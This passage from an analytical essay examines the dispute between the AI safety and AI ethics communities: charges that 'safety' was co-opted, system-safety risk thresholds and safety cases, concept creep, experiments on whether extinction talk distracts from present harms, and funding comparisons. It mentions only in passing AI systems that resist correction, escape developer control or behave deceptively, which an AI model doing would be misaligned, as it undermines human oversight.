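A safety advocate could object that cooperation at a distance merely keeps the two agendas separate, and this is largely true of the letters. The signatories of the Bletchley and March 2024 letters accepted that future risks deserve attention but endorsed no measure aimed specifically at catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, had endorsed two of AI Now's proposals by name and asked for nothing in return. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's warning about using the other community's concerns as cover could apply to these letters too.

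But keeping a separate agenda can also be useful. The alliance behind the Pro-Human declaration produced 33 principles without mentioning discrimination. The signatories of the March letter wrote their own demands, which kept discrimination before the officials running the AI Safety Institute. Groups that kept their distance could still join an alliance later. Public Citizen and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed both the March letter and the April funding request, and two years later they endorsed the declaration.

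The objection is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who made real concessions to the safety side and now study some of its main questions. Their talks with the *AI 2027* team may have influenced them, but rapid progress in AI could explain their shift just as well.

Cooperation at a distance works least well when a policy that protects against one danger makes another worse, as with open models. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to support open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. For that to work, people on both sides would need to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The joint text said in November 2025 that the two groups behind it were still working together on ways to measure which of their two futures was arriving.

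## The charge that safety groups took over the word "safety"

Some critics of AI safety object to its name. Long before ChatGPT, engineers in the field of system safety kept the physical risks of aircraft, nuclear plants and similar systems below agreed levels. The critics say that AI companies and safety groups borrowed this field's vocabulary, and the public trust that goes with it, but dropped its limits on harm. If they are right, a scholar who joins a campaign for "AI safety" may be helping a lower standard gain public trust.

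The name also affects who gets a hearing. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries influence which researchers people treat as experts and include in political debates. A minister who sets up an AI safety institute will look for AI safety experts, and these could be people who certify reactor controls, study deceptive models or audit hiring software.

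### How engineers set a limit

According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), system safety became widespread in industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. Its engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and they call a system safe if the risk is acceptable, even if some risk remains. To use that definition, somebody has to set a risk threshold, the level above which people must act and below which they may accept the risk.

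Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear plants of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a faulty valve at a plant would expose each neighbour to a 1-in-20 chance of death every year without any protection. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, engineers would have to cut the risk by a factor of 500. They grade protective systems by "safety integrity level", and a factor of 500 falls within level 2, which covers factors from 100 to 1,000. An automatic shutdown system would have to work at least 499 out of every 500 times it is needed.

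The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. An inspector who finds that the shutdown system fails once in 50 attempts can point to exactly which claim is false.

### What Khlaaf and Myers West argue

Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), make the charge most fully in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Heidy Khlaaf is the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but they think low military standards could spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy.

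They begin with Starr's view that, in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks and let people who represent the public set the limits. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made the decision themselves. He also distinguished two ways of counting harm. Someone who only adds up totals will treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each, while someone who cares about individuals will think the first much worse. Starr thought that armies and autocracies tend to count totals and that democracies use both methods. This contrast resembles the difference in values between the AI safety and AI ethics communities.

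No legislature or international body has agreed how much harm from AI is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own limits instead, and justify them by citing an arms race with China and existential risks that the two authors describe as speculative. They call the result "safety revisionism" and trace it through three terms.

The most important term is "safety" itself. System safety engineers ask what harm a system could do in a particular setting, while AI developers often ask whether a model is aligned or what dangerous things it can do in general. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general. They also reject the view that an AI system is acceptable if it does as well as the average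 person, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways.

Their second term is "safety case". Under Google DeepMind's rules for its most advanced models, the company sets a target on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West say this is backwards, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit society has already chosen. Other developers' cases are meant to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but the cases do not define catastrophe or specify how small its probability must be.

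The third is "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. Other people often get around the adjusted safeguards.

Khlaaf and Myers West worry that officials who approve military systems will hear familiar words and assume that somebody has done the checks those words usually imply. They criticise a US Defense Department task force for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of testing them for particular missions. They also describe how the Israeli military has used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets in Gaza, although such models are known to be poor at Arabic.

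Khlaaf and Myers West also think the looser meaning of "safety" has damaged the word's reputation. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as reliable power plants would. They reply that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

Khlaaf repeated the charge in June 2026 in an episode of *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series from Computer Says Maybe. According to the programme's notes, the AI industry is trying to "redefine and shrink" her field so that it can rush shoddy technology into armies, economies and infrastructure. The notes also describe the industry's safety benchmarks as meaningless at best and, at worst, proof that today's language models are unsafe.

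That autumn Khlaaf took the argument to a wider audience, as AI Now Institute's *Related Press* records. In *Nature* she wrote that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and said of claims about extinction, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

The criticism of safety cases is the strongest part of this argument. If a company chooses the limit, writes the case and decides whether the case succeeds, the public has no say at any stage. The history is less convincing. Khlaaf and Myers West say that democratic deliberation produced the nuclear limits, but Starr, a technologist, recommended the figure they give as an example. They also cite the US nuclear regulator's document on safety goals, but it dates from 1983, when American utilities had been running reactors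 for about 25 years. Early nuclear power, like AI today, went ahead before anyone had settled how safe it needed to be.

Their definition of safety also covers more of AI safety's concerns than they suggest. They accuse AI researchers of confusing safety with a system's intent, but their definition requires that a safe system not harm its surroundings, "including due to the system intent itself". An AI system that deliberately killed people would plainly fail that test. Their real objection is that nobody has good evidence of how likely this is.

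### Three accusations

Khlaaf and Myers West make the charge against AI companies, safety organisations and governments together. The evidence against each is different and is strongest against the companies.

#### Against companies

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but say little about who faces the consequences when somebody gets hurt. Anthropic compared its evaluations to monitoring nuclear plants and flight-testing aircraft, but it wrote its own "AI Safety Levels", whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator.

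The companies were cautious about outside control. Google advised governments not to change general liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Anthropic supported some regulation but wanted it to be "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues also found that the companies present safety as a process that nobody can finish before release. Aircraft engineers also go on learning from faults for decades, but an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design.

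De and colleagues used an interpretive method designed to reveal how language maintains power, so they were likely to find some examples. They also had no comparison group. An aircraft maker's website may be just as vague about who pays after a crash, but courts and regulators will decide who pays, whatever the website says.

Some safety advocates make a similar complaint about misleading claims of safety. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote a paper on "safetywashing", which means presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. The muckrAIkers podcast episode *The Co-opting of Safety*, which accuses technology companies of taking over the word "safety", lists the paper as a reference.

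#### Against safety advocates

The philosopher Émile Torres accuses safety advocates of taking over the word "safety" in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), warning readers that "AI safety" does not mean what they probably think. In an earlier episode of Computer Says Maybe, Shazeda Ahmed, who had spoken at the Stanford workshop, discussed AI safety as a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency. According to the programme's notes, much of this comes from American fears that China will build human-level AI first. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and say that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

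That is a poor description of the groups behind the both-and offers. Brauner and Chan opposed lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice wanted developers to pass independent tests and get a licence before releasing an advanced system. Their proposal set no numerical limit, but it is much closer to aviation rules than anything De and colleagues found on the companies' websites, and it resembles what Khlaaf asked for in *Nature*.

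The accusation fits some other people better. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an article by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about keeping America's AI advantage. Amodei had also signed the extinction statement. When a company's leaders are safety advocates, it is hard to say whether companies or safety advocates borrowed the word.

Safety researchers have also used engineering terms loosely. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise a 2024 paper on safety cases, co-written by the safety researcher David Krueger, for making claims about catastrophe without clear numerical thresholds.

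But applying Starr's limit would not necessarily help the critics. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 for each person, ten times Starr's upper limit. Anyone who accepted both the estimate and the limit would have to conclude that the work should stop until it was safer.

Khlaaf would presumably reject the estimate as unfalsifiable. Masley (2026), in *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much*, concedes that nobody can clearly test such predictions now. He replies that the same is true of forecasts of a war with China and of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and that worries about AI break no scientific law. This is a fair defence of taking extinction seriously, but a weak defence of putting the worry into a "safety case", because engineers expect a safety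 case to contain evidence about a particular system.

The lack of evidence may also be temporary. In September 2026 Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped a recent hack well before it reached data belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. A month later her colleague Boyan Milanov, in a *New York Times* article about AI's "rogue behavior", blamed companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. Both argued that established engineering works. But if AI systems' bad behaviour now causes real incidents, engineers can start to count them, and at least some fears about losing control will become easier to test.

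#### Against governments

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse governments mostly of failing to set limits and letting developers fill the gap. This seems right, but failing to define safety is different from taking over the word.

Alondra Nelson made the accusation more directly, telling Semafor in 2024 that work on safe algorithms had always defined safety broadly and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future advanced systems. The institute's own description of its work only partly supports her. In it, the institute listed a system's influence on democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. Nelson could still be right about its priorities, since an institute can list discrimination as a safety concern and still assign most of its staff to other problems, such as biological weapons.

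The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025, when Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that "safety" covers harm in general, while "security" often implies an attacker. A welfare algorithm that treats people unfairly usually involves no attacker, and a model that escapes its developers' control need not involve one, so the British name doesn't suit the ethics or the safety community very well. If safety advocates had taken over the word to influence governments, they did not keep that advantage for long.

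### Who stretched the word

The charge depends partly on who used the word first. System safety engineers have the oldest claim to "safety", but the worry about uncontrollable machines is old too. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces this worry to the early days of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of the field, warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

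According to Semafor, for most of the decade before 2024 "AI safety" was an informal term among a small group of people worried about catastrophe. People who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. A safety researcher gives a similar account in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, quoting a 2021 doctoral thesis. "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on reducing existential risk, but "alignment" had become more popular because it was more specific. The researcher describes recently meeting someone who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the person might have said the opposite.

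This history makes it hard to argue that safety advocates took the word from AI ethics. Nelson is right that technology companies had "trust and safety" teams, but neither of the main AI ethics conferences has "safety" in its name. The system safety engineers would have the strongest claim to the word against AI safety.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), also from the University of York, examines how the meaning of "safety" changed. It borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as bullying online or at work, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended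 act.

Fearnley and Habli start from the system safety definition, which covers unacceptable risks to human health, property and the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread vertically to emotional wellbeing, for instance when a chatbot makes a lonely person more dependent on it. They say it has also spread horizontally, to existential risk and to systemic injustice, meaning harm to whole communities or to institutions such as democracy.

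Ethics scholars did much of the broadening of "safety" to cover injustice. In *Science*, Lazar and Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe includes dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the British government for an "expansive" definition of safety, and its list of harms included discriminatory hiring software and poor working conditions. The organisations that wrote to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 wanted it to work on racial bias in medicine.

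After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

Some safety advocates had the opposite complaint to Khlaaf's: they thought "safety" had come to include too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Semafor that preventing extinction and making sure banks' AI systems offer fair loans are different projects and need different names. He suspected that people who work on bias were widening the term deliberately, to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, only wanted people to name the problem they meant, such as deepfakes. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the article, compared the broad use of "safety" to asking America's workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers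 and cut carbon emissions.

Yudkowsky offered no evidence for his suspicion. It resembles the accusation against his own side, because in both cases people saw a word they relied on take on a new meaning and assumed that somebody had planned the change.

Fearnley and Habli themselves attribute most of the change to technology. A reactor's control system cannot act as a teenager's companion or screen a million job applicants, so its engineers never had to decide whether harms from such uses were a matter of safety. Engineers began asking that question themselves. In *AI Safety*, an article in a newsletter for safety engineers, Habli and McDermid (2024) wrote that AI was pressing them to rethink the limits of their field.

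However, the paper on concept creep relies on selected quotations and does not measure how often people used each meaning or when. Its classification of existential risk is also debatable. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as a new kind of harm partly because it includes humanity losing the freedom to shape its future, as well as extinction. That is reasonable, but death is the most basic harm in system safety, so deaths caused by AI fit the engineers' definition better than unfair lending does.

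An ethics scholar should therefore be careful about appealing to system safety. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm to the traditional definition but leave out systemic harm, because they do not think engineers' present methods can identify and measure it. They would put discrimination under "ethical AI". Khlaaf and Myers West's own definition centres on human lives, the environment and critical assets. It would include a biased health-care algorithm that left sick people untreated, but might exclude a false face match that jailed an innocent person for a night.

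### What researchers publish under the name

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that papers on AI safety are not mostly about extinction, which suggests that people worried about extinction have not taken over the research itself. They searched two databases of academic papers, followed up citations from 11 influential works, and read the results to select 383 papers that were clearly about making AI safe.

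They then sorted the papers by the kind of risk each one addressed. Some papers dealt with more than one, which produced 475 entries:

| Type of risk | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% |
| Badly specified systems | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control over the system | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration during learning | 54 | 11.4% |
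| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% |

The largest group of papers covered ordinary questions about reliability, such as whether a classifier still works when some of its training data is wrong. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group, alongside work on systems that modify themselves or resist correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology.

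The way they searched makes this result less surprising. They looked for machine learning papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and many people who write about robust classifiers would probably not say they work in AI safety. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Some of the larger groups of papers overlap with that work, since those on a lack of control include papers about systems whose goals differ from people's.

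Even so, the review counts against the strongest version of the charge, because engineers were still publishing plenty of ordinary safety research under that name. It supports a weaker version about public discussion, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think has recently narrowed to existential risk and may have overshadowed decades of engineering. A minister who reads newspapers and not conference papers could easily think that AI safety is only about extinction.

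They also sorted the 383 papers by method and found that only seven were mainly about testing AI systems in the real world, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West. System safety begins with the questions of where a system will be used and how many errors the people affected would accept, but a researcher can make a classifier more robust without asking either one.

### Takeover or drift

Wang explains the word's many meanings more charitably, arguing that AI safety is a "boundary object", sociologists' term for something that different groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, job losses and biological weapons under the same heading.

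The ambiguity causes trouble when lawmakers have to decide what a developer must do. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, about mass casualties and other extreme damage. A chatbot that discriminated against job applicants but could not help anyone build a weapon might count as safe under the bill but not under the blueprint.

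A deliberate takeover should look different from this, with people who knew the older meaning, replaced it and kept benefiting from the trust attached to it. It should also have weakened some rule or standard. In ordinary drift, several groups stretch a word in different directions to fit their own problems, without anyone needing to plan it.

AI companies come closest to having taken over the word "safety." Anthropic cited nuclear power and aviation as models while setting its own limits, so it knew how those industries work and benefited from the comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that borrowed terms "can mislead" the officials who approve military systems, but they do not identify an official who waived a requirement because a developer had supplied a new kind of safety case. Approval records might contain such an example, though many would be secret.

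The case against safety advocates is much weaker. They had been using "AI safety" in their own sense for years before governments took it up, and ethics scholars, companies and safety engineers have all since used the word in other senses, which looks much more like drift than a takeover. Safety advocates may still have made it easier for companies to sound rigorous, particularly by talking about safety cases that set no limits, but several also campaigned for the kind of outside control the companies were resisting.

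AI would probably also have lacked proper risk thresholds if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on them can take decades. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a similar history in aviation, where early inspections developed into today's strict rules as people learned from failures. Thresholds are also missing where safety advocates have had little influence, such as in British policing, where forces went on using biased face-matching software.

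## The charge that safety groups absorb attention and funding

Critics of AI safety also say that it uses up attention and money that could help people whom AI systems harm today. This distraction argument challenges the central promise of the both-and offers, that nobody would have to choose between the two kinds of work. That promise means little if talk of extinction leaves less time and money for dealing with discrimination.

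Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, made this argument against the pause letter in 2023. In comments republished by the institute, she objected that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, that many creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were overselling their products. She said the letter's focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." That October, Joy Buolamwini extended the complaint to funding, saying that people who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones shift "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

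Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The public, lawmakers and donors have limited attention and money.
2. Talk of catastrophe attracts a lot of both.
3. The catastrophes are speculative, while present harms are well documented.
4. People whom AI harms now therefore get less help than they otherwise would.

Most critics did not explain how the loss comes about. Blake Richards and three co-authors tried to in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so everyone ends up looking at the same thing. But they were worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics losing out, not about biased software. If attention is finite, something loses out, but it could be almost anything. Someone drawn to AI by a headline about extinction might read less about football and more about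 facial recognition. The critics' argument therefore needs a further premise, that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from present AI harms in particular.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test so far of how talk of existential risk from AI affects ordinary people. The title of their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, states the result. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

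The participants were in four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

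The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings, in points on the scale given in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, since with so many a few are likely to look significant by chance. An asterisk marks effects that stayed significant at the 5 per cent level after the correction.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
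|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5) | | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

People who had read about existential threats thought AI was more capable of causing them. Most of their ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or barely changed, whereas these ratings should have fallen if the reading had distracted people from those harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

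The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which would be worrying if it were real but was probably noise. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear again in the June study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every type of outcome instead of one chosen at random.

A more basic limitation of the experiments is that participants didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and discrimination a nine, while a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

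Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that talk of extinction holds the public's attention. They write that it has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They say public concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages to confirm this. If they are right, the critics overestimate how much public attention talk of extinction has absorbed.

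Effective altruists have also collected some evidence, which is weaker but mostly supports the same conclusion. In a survey of 82 people, those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it slightly more.

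The other evidence comes from Google searches since January 2022. When searches about existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

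These estimates allow for changes in general interest in AI, but assume that nothing else drives both kinds of search. The pause letter broke that assumption, because it put extinction in the news in the same week that Bender and her co-authors attacked the letter. Many people probably looked Bender up because of the quarrel. They may have learned something about exploited workers, but searching for a critic of extinction talk is not the same as being concerned about the harms she studies.

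### What lawmakers spend time on

None of this is much evidence about governments. A voter can worry about one more thing without worrying less about the others, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and an official who spends a month on biological weapons cannot spend that month on welfare software. Officials also hear mostly from groups with enough staff to meet them regularly.

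*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

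Critics can point to Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that bias and misinformation were better left to national governments and to international talks already under way. This division of labour is sensible if somebody then addresses those problems. In British policing, at least, that work went slowly, and inspectors were still finding bias in the face-matching software three years later.

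The American record is harder to reconcile with the argument that concern about extinction pushes other issues off the agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns.

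But mentioning a topic in an order doesn't guarantee much protection. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) pointed out that the order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to govern the large models. It described the order's language on harms rooted in historical injustice as "far vaguer", with calls for standards and guidelines that might never be enforceable.

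This is a much better test than counting topics, since it is based on what a company would have to do. It still doesn't show that fear of catastrophe caused the difference, because the White House may have used whatever legal powers were available.

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, accepted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that politicians were giving both camps some of what they wanted under the name of "safe AI", but he thought this would change the remedies on offer. He compared the situation to President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans' "right to safety" from lawless violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whom Chen cites, the promise made lawful violence seem more legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracies. Chen feared that campaigners on AI would likewise get audits and reporting rules while companies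 went on collecting data and weakening workers.

If Chen is right, present harms could get plenty of attention but not the right kind. But it is hard to blame safety advocates alone for this, because ethics researchers helped develop algorithmic auditing, and their organisations have asked governments for more testing and transparency in almost every joint letter since 2023.

Discrimination competes for lawmakers' time with near-term security risks as well as with fear of catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a report in which Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks listed in the report are cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. A scholar who studies wrongful denial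 of benefits could therefore win the argument about extinction and still find that lawmakers put cybercrime first.

The alarm may even have helped the EU regulate AI. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version. They were sceptical about the letter's more extreme fears but agreed that powerful AI needed quick political attention, and their intervention possibly sped up the EU's AI Act. This is one case, and nobody can say how the Act would have fared otherwise.

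AI ethics had done rather well with governments long before 2023. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say that it had "unusual success" for a new area of technology policy, and that government documents on AI very often include long sections on ethics. Comparing hearings, staff and enforcement before and after 2023 would show whether ethics has since lost that influence, and would be far more informative than another survey.

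### How money built the safety field

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues at Princeton began to study how AI safety had grown from a hobby of a few small communities into an influence on governments. They first identified the research, fellowships, community groups and institutions that funders were paying for, then described the field these had produced. They also read the field's founding texts and traced the texts' links to effective altruism and longtermism.

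The resulting paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describes four activities that hold the field together:

- Online forums and career advice bring newcomers in and direct them towards jobs. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, for example, might point a young programmer to alignment work at OpenAI.
- Forecasters predict when AI will reach particular abilities. When a model gets there early, people in the field often take it as a reason to spend more on safety.
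- Researchers study problems such as alignment and unexpected new abilities. Privacy and algorithmic bias come under a catch-all heading, "systemic safety".
- Prize competitions, some with up to $1 million to share between winners, spread these research questions. Organisers increasingly held them at ordinary computer science conferences.

Sociologists use "epistemic culture" to mean the habits through which a community decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that even newcomers with no interest in effective altruism must pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped. In 2022 much of the new money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community it had helped expand continued.

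The paper begins with an imaginary student who is interested in the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She looks for like-minded people, joins a group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading about safety in her spare time. The paper doesn't count how many real students follow this path, but if they are common, AI ethics may have lost people to AI safety without losing any money. This is plausible, because a first-year student with a vague wish to do good will often join whichever group offers free dinners and a reading list.

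Ahmed asks whether safety's ideas could end up "crowding out other points of view", but does not claim to have shown that they have. Her team's research could not have shown it, because they chose not to study AI ethics and other parallel communities in depth. The research does show that safety's prominence owes a lot to patient, well-funded organising, as well as to the merits of its arguments.

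Ahmed cited as an example of possible crowding out a proposal, made around the time of the Bletchley summit, that companies spend up to 30 per cent of their research budgets on AI safety. She worried that well-documented problems such as discriminatory hiring tools would then seem less urgent. Her fear is reasonable because safety would compete with other research for the same budget, but whether it came true would depend on what counted as safety. A similar proposal from Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors also covered ethical use.

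### Who has the money

Safety has far more philanthropic money than ethics, and the gap seems to be growing. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Then called Open Philanthropy, it had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The funding platform Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November) estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 alone.

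Manifund lists 13 safety funders, and its figures for them add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total is probably also too high because it includes money that may not go to AI safety. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks, which need not all involve AI. Another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants by November and whose priorities include AI's effects on young people. Even half the 2026 total would be well above the 2025 figure.

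On the ethics side, ten American foundations said in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over how long. On 14 October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched a programme called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years.

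That averages $100 million a year, but not all of it will go to AI ethics as ethics scholars would define it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities, which are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The money could therefore pay for artists' copyright claims or for better use of AI in schools. The foundations will also make many of the grants through their existing programmes, so some of the $500 million may be money they would have given anyway.

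The first grants from the shared fund were small. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and $3 million for a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is used. More than half of the $18 million was set aside for a later open call.

| Money | Period | Amount |
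|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | up to 2023 | $330 million |
| 13 safety funders | 2025 | about $570 million |
| The same 13 funders, expected | 2026 | up to $1.85 billion |
| Ten foundations' pledge on current harms | from November 2023 | over $200 million |
| Humanity AI pledge | five years from October 2025 | $500 million |
| Humanity AI's first shared grants | 2026 | $18 million |

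These figures leave out universities, other foundations and the companies' own teams, so they don't give an exact ratio, but the difference in scale is clear. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. That is more than Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year, and 320 times what DAIR got from the shared fund.

Government money is harder to compare. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders of safety research around 2023, as bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU began to pay for it. The data look incomplete, since they include only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the popular field of working out what happens inside a model. Philanthropy is also growing so fast in 2026 that it may have moved back ahead.

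Ethics has no obvious equivalent. Much of the government spending on protecting people from deployed AI comes out of the general budgets of equality, consumer and data protection regulators. A regulator that investigates a biased hiring tool is doing what ethics scholars want, but the term "AI" may not appear anywhere in its accounts.

### Unequal or displaced

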